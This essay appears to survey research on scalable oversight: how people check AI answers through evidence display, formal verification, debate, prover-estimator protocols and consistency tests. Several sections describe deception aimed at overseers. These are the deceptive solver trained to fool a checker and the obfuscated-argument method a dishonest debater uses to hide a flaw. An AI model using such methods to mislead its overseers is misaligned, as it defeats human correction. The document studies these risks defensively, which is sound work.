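Rewarding correct answers also doesn't seem to make citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the agents' citations followed the added words about as often as the original model's did. In the remaining comparison, one agent's citations did so 3.0 percentage points more often. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so a small improvement is possible. Khan and Bhuyan propose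 penalising a model during training whenever its citation moves to the added words, but haven't tested this.

Another remedy is to show people the evidence without the model's verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* by asking people to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

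People who saw the fact-checker's search results and quoted evidence were correct 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when it was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong. Evidence alone was the only kind of help that improved people's judgment when the fact-checker was right without harming it when the fact-checker was wrong.

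In a later round with more practised people, the evidence no longer made a significant difference. People who saw the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, did worse than those without help.

Jain and colleagues also combined human and model verdicts, using the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise the majority verdict of people who had seen the evidence. The combined verdicts were right for 91.3% of all the sentences, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. The method saves human effort, but people never check the answers the fact-checker is confident about, including any that rest on shortcuts.

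Showing people a second possible answer has had mixed results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points, a statistically insignificant gain, when it was wrong. A second answer can't help much if it is also wrong, or if people have no good way to choose between the two.

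True and sufficient evidence can also mislead people if it is incomplete. In the housing case, Arunkumar V found that a family could fix the stated problem and still fail. Asking models to list every rule that caused a refusal reduced this problem for every openly available model that had room to improve. An overseer could likewise ask for all the evidence that bears on an answer, including any against it, before asking people whether that evidence is enough.

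## What is left of the check when the task exceeds the overseer?

The check works only if people recognise sufficient evidence when they see it. They do so less often as tasks get harder, so the check flags more answers that are well grounded, just because people couldn't follow the evidence.

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 50 were badly grounded and people caught 45 of them. If people still catch 45 but also flag every sound answer they can't follow, a flag quickly stops being a useful sign of bad grounding.

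| Sound answers people can't follow | Sound answers flagged | Bad answers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 of 950 | 45 of 50 | 32% |
| 50% | 475 of 950 | 45 of 50 | 9% |
| 90% | 855 of 950 | 45 of 50 | 5% |

In the last row, people flag 900 answers and pass 100. Exactly 5% of each group is badly grounded, so a flag doesn't help identify the bad answers. If people couldn't follow 95% of the sound answers, only 4.7% of flagged answers would be badly grounded, compared with 9.5% of the rest. If the model had also learned which evidence persuades people, they would catch fewer than 45 of the bad answers, and the flag would stop being useful sooner.

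The overseer should first check whether people accept the complete evidence for answers already known to be right, as with laypeople asked about a patch of skin. The hardest tasks, though, may have no known answers to use for this check.

Some hard tasks have answers that are much easier to check than others. An answer may take decades to find but minutes to check, or a computer may be able to check it. Checking is hardest where experts don't agree on what a good answer looks like.

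### Hard to find, easy to check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point in a space to another point. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, the map never sends two points very close together to the same place. The conjecture was that this holds for any two points, however far apart.

In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the help of the AI model Claude Fable. With u = 1 + xy, it sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

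- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both u and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two coordinates are zero, so both points go to the same place. The remaining step is to calculate the determinant, which is −2 everywhere.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao calls verification of the map extremely quick but thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. The determinant of a map like this could have had 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which had to cancel, while a polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The explanation came after the map was found, and Tao's version still contains a step for which he had no fully satisfactory geometric reason.

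People's judgment is reliable here even though the task was far beyond most of them. The map and the two points are sufficient evidence for anyone who can do the algebra, whether the model found them by insight or luck. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified the map with a proof checker, a program that tests every logical step. An overseer deciding whether to trust the model's next answer still has to ask about its grounds, unless that answer also comes with evidence this easy to check.

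### What a proof checker leaves to people

Most proofs are too long to check in this way, but a proof checker can verify them if someone writes them in a formal language. OpenAI did this in September 2026 for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, writing the proof for the checker Lean and verifying it took 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra. People can then know that the conclusion follows from the definitions without having to follow the argument.

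People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. The official problem contains several statements, and OpenAI said that it had established "statement 'C' (and also 'D')". The result is that a smooth fluid, initially at rest, can develop a singularity (a point where the equations break down) in finite time. A fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, so the theorem must involve an outside force. If a reader thought the theorem was about a fluid with no outside force, Lean couldn't detect that mistake.

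A formal statement can mean something very different from its title. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Two Lean-checked projects online are presented as proofs, one that the answer is yes and the other that it is no. At least one must contain a definition or starting assumption that doesn't mean what its title suggests.

For a proof like this, the overseer should therefore show people the statement, definitions and assumptions, and ask whether those would settle the original question. These are much shorter than the proof, but judging them still takes an expert.

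### When the answer key is wrong

Experts can also be wrong about questions in their own field. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, with solutions, from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, though several of those 49 answers seemed wrong at first. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time.

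An overseer who flagged each mismatch with the answer key would have raised a false alarm every time. The experts could settle the matter because each problem had a definite answer that they could recalculate. But they looked again because Astra had disagreed with them, so the same procedure could miss an error that Astra shared. Other tests have faulty keys too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports broken evaluations in leading physics benchmarks after experts regraded the answers.

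### When experts disagree about what is good

Nobody can check by calculation which of two research proposals is better. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, so if one had flagged a model's choice, the other would have cleared it almost half the time.

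To get a usable answer key, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals on which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these 92 preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%. The others did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

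These low scores may reflect poor judgment by the models or a poor standard. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers who judged the proposals had too few resources to form a considered opinion. They had 90 minutes for the proposals from five prompts, or about six minutes per proposal.

There is also a more specific fault that the averages don't show. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different prompts. If the researchers calculated both figures the same way, it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt, which is well below chance. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although they were instructed not to focus on this.

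Models match experts better on some other tests of research judgment. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-written research ideas on six criteria. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. The ideas came from six systems, so they may have varied more in quality than the proposals in *TASTE*, which would make them easier to rank. Soundness, the criterion closest to whether an idea is well grounded, was the hardest to agree on for both experts and models. It was also the only criterion on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another.

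### Asking about one step at a time

People who can't judge a whole argument may still be able to judge its parts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large change to a computer program. One model writes the code, and another looks for faults and reports that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the second disputes a step that uses a library (code written by someone else). The disagreement narrows to which version of the library the company has installed, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

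Checking every step would be less efficient, and small errors of judgment would add up. Suppose people wrongly reject 1% of sound steps, and these errors are independent. They would then accept only 37% of sound 100-step arguments (0.99¹⁰⁰) and flag the other 63%. With the same 50 bad answers in 1,000, only about 7% of the flagged answers would be bad. The programming example is attractive because people judge only the one step that decides the whole disagreement.

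### Debate with people as judges

In *debate*, two models argue for rival answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early experiments, which mostly used reading questions. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help judges who lacked full access to the text. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success when the debaters could see a passage that was hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) attributes the advantage in such experiments to debaters bringing out evidence from the passage, and notes that later work found smaller gains in mathematics,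 coding and logic. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, by contrast, many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

Judges in the hidden-passage experiments lacked the text, but they could understand quotations from it. An overseer given every page of an advanced physics calculation may still be unable to tell whether it is right. Success with hidden passages is therefore only weak evidence that debate would help this overseer.

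Carro and colleagues came closer to that situation by testing people on ten unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

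The rise is statistically significant, but the percentages fit a group of 92 people, and in a group of that size the final accuracy of 57.6% is not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started well below 50%, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. When Carro and colleagues pooled this group with another that had read debates, accuracy was 61.3% overall but 75.0% among the roughly one in four judgments made with the most confidence.

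Groups that pooled their members' verdicts by majority vote did better, going from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussing a debate after reading it added nothing.

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found a benefit from debate. It helped people judge disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately than consultancy did, but the people it helped most already held mainstream beliefs. Oversight needs debate to work for people who start with mistaken beliefs.

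Consultancy may also be too weak a baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that researchers normally instruct the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time. An assistant in ordinary use chooses which answer to defend, so people who consult one may do better than these experiments suggest.

Language models cannot yet dependably replace the human judges. In the COVID-19 study, models given the personas of participants were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. But in Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. It made no significant difference to several other models.

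### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to make its work easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried this on school mathematics problems, with a small model as the checker. They trained one version of a larger model to write correct solutions that the checker would accept, and another to write wrong solutions that would fool it. They trained the checker on solutions from both. People with limited time judged the helpful version's solutions more accurately as training went on, although they had taken no part in it.

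The human evaluators also became worse at judging the deceptive model's solutions. Training for checkability can therefore help an overseer only if the model optimizes for correct answers, or if another check catches the persuasive errors. Kirchner and colleagues chose problems that people could solve given enough time, so the experiment shows that training can save people effort, but not that it can help them check solutions to problems beyond their ability.

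### Flaws that neither side can find

Splitting an argument and debating its parts both rely on someone being able to find the bad part. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated and judged physics questions. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither knew where the error was. The paper calls this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

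They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number that is known to be the product of smaller primes, though nobody knows which. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks some number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The physics arguments were more troublesome because they looked like honest ones.

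To build such an argument, the debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and supports the answer, then defend the claim with another one chosen the same way. After many rounds, they have either reached something true or assumed enough falsehoods to support almost anything.

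A check that asks people about one piece of evidence at a time can easily miss a single flaw in a long argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal flaw, someone who examines 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Nearly every step people see will deserve approval, yet the conclusion will be false. Rejecting all long arguments would also reject honest ones, which can be just as long and just as easily upset by one mistake. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments and found that some would require the judge to be at least 99% confident in single steps, which they consider unreasonable.

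They also point out that an expert may know the answer from long experience and be unable to justify it to a layperson except by building a separate argument. The same could be true of an honest model. The evidence people find sufficient would then be sound, but the model wouldn't have relied on it. An overseer who insisted on an explanation that was both faithful and easy to follow might get neither.

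### Replies to the objection

One reply is to make the model write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, so that no flaw stays hidden. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to requiring documentation that explains how and why every part of a program works. This approach gives up the efficiency that made debate attractive. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that the version people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the model's own calculation is short.

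Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changing who has to find the flaw:

1. The *prover* splits its answer into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins. In the factoring example, the estimator could give both claims low or middling probabilities. The prover would have to show that one of them was too low, which it couldn't reliably do without knowing the factors.

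The proof shows that an honest estimator can, on average, defeat a dishonest prover without using much more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the conclusion. The method protects the overseer from accepting false answers, but it rejects a true answer if every efficient way of splitting it up is unstable.

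It is hard to say how much would be lost, because the result is a theorem about idealised debaters and judges, and nobody knows how many important arguments are stable. Three of the researchers later found and fixed an error in how the theorem's first version defined stability.

### Tests that don't need an expert

An overseer who can't judge the evidence can still test how the model's answer responds to changes. These tests reveal some poorly grounded answers, but a model can pass all of them and still be wrong.

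The most useful tests change something that can't affect the right answer. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two research proposals, the models' probability of preferring one of them changed by up to 25 percentage points. An overseer can recognize this as a fault without knowing which proposal is better, because the order doesn't affect their quality. The models that were more sensitive to order also tended to agree less with the researchers, so the test seems to reveal something about the quality of the models' judgment.

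Other changes to a question should change the response. One problem in *TheoPhysEval* was set in four-dimensional spacetime but closely resembled a published calculation in five dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the published formulas without adapting them. An overseer who knew only that the number of dimensions matters could have asked the question in both four and five dimensions and compared the formulas in the working. Someone still has to think of the right change, which is difficult when the model may be using a signal that people can't see.

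*Removing* part of the evidence takes even less knowledge. Chandra and colleagues ran the same physics problems with and without access to the web. Astra solved 49 with it and 46 without it, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. The weaker models' scores changed by two to five problems, and one model's score improved. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Taking away the web therefore left published formulas in the models' memory, so the small changes don't show that the models could do without them.

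The comparison was more revealing for single answers. On one problem, Opus with web access found a relevant paper and used the paper's starting values instead of the question's. It didn't make this mistake without the web. An overseer who couldn't do the calculation might still have noticed that the two runs used different starting values and checked the question to see which were right.

*Agreement across models* is the easiest test to run, but its reliability depends on which models the overseer compares. With web access, Astra solved every problem that any other model solved. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 problems. If an overseer had flagged Astra's answer to every problem that DeepSeek got wrong, 22 of the 23 flags would have been false alarms. A weak reference model has the same limitation as a person who can't follow the solution. Using Opus as the reference instead would have produced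 three false alarms.

Models can also agree because they make the same mistake. In the problem about four-dimensional spacetime, three of the five models calculated lengths instead of areas when they had no web access. Discussion between models can make this worse. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three judges, all copies of one language model. After a debate, a judge who was the only one with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up the right answer 18.7% of the time and corrected the wrong one 25.8% of the time. An overseer who wants to use agreement as evidence should therefore choose different models of similar ability and record their answers before they see one another's.
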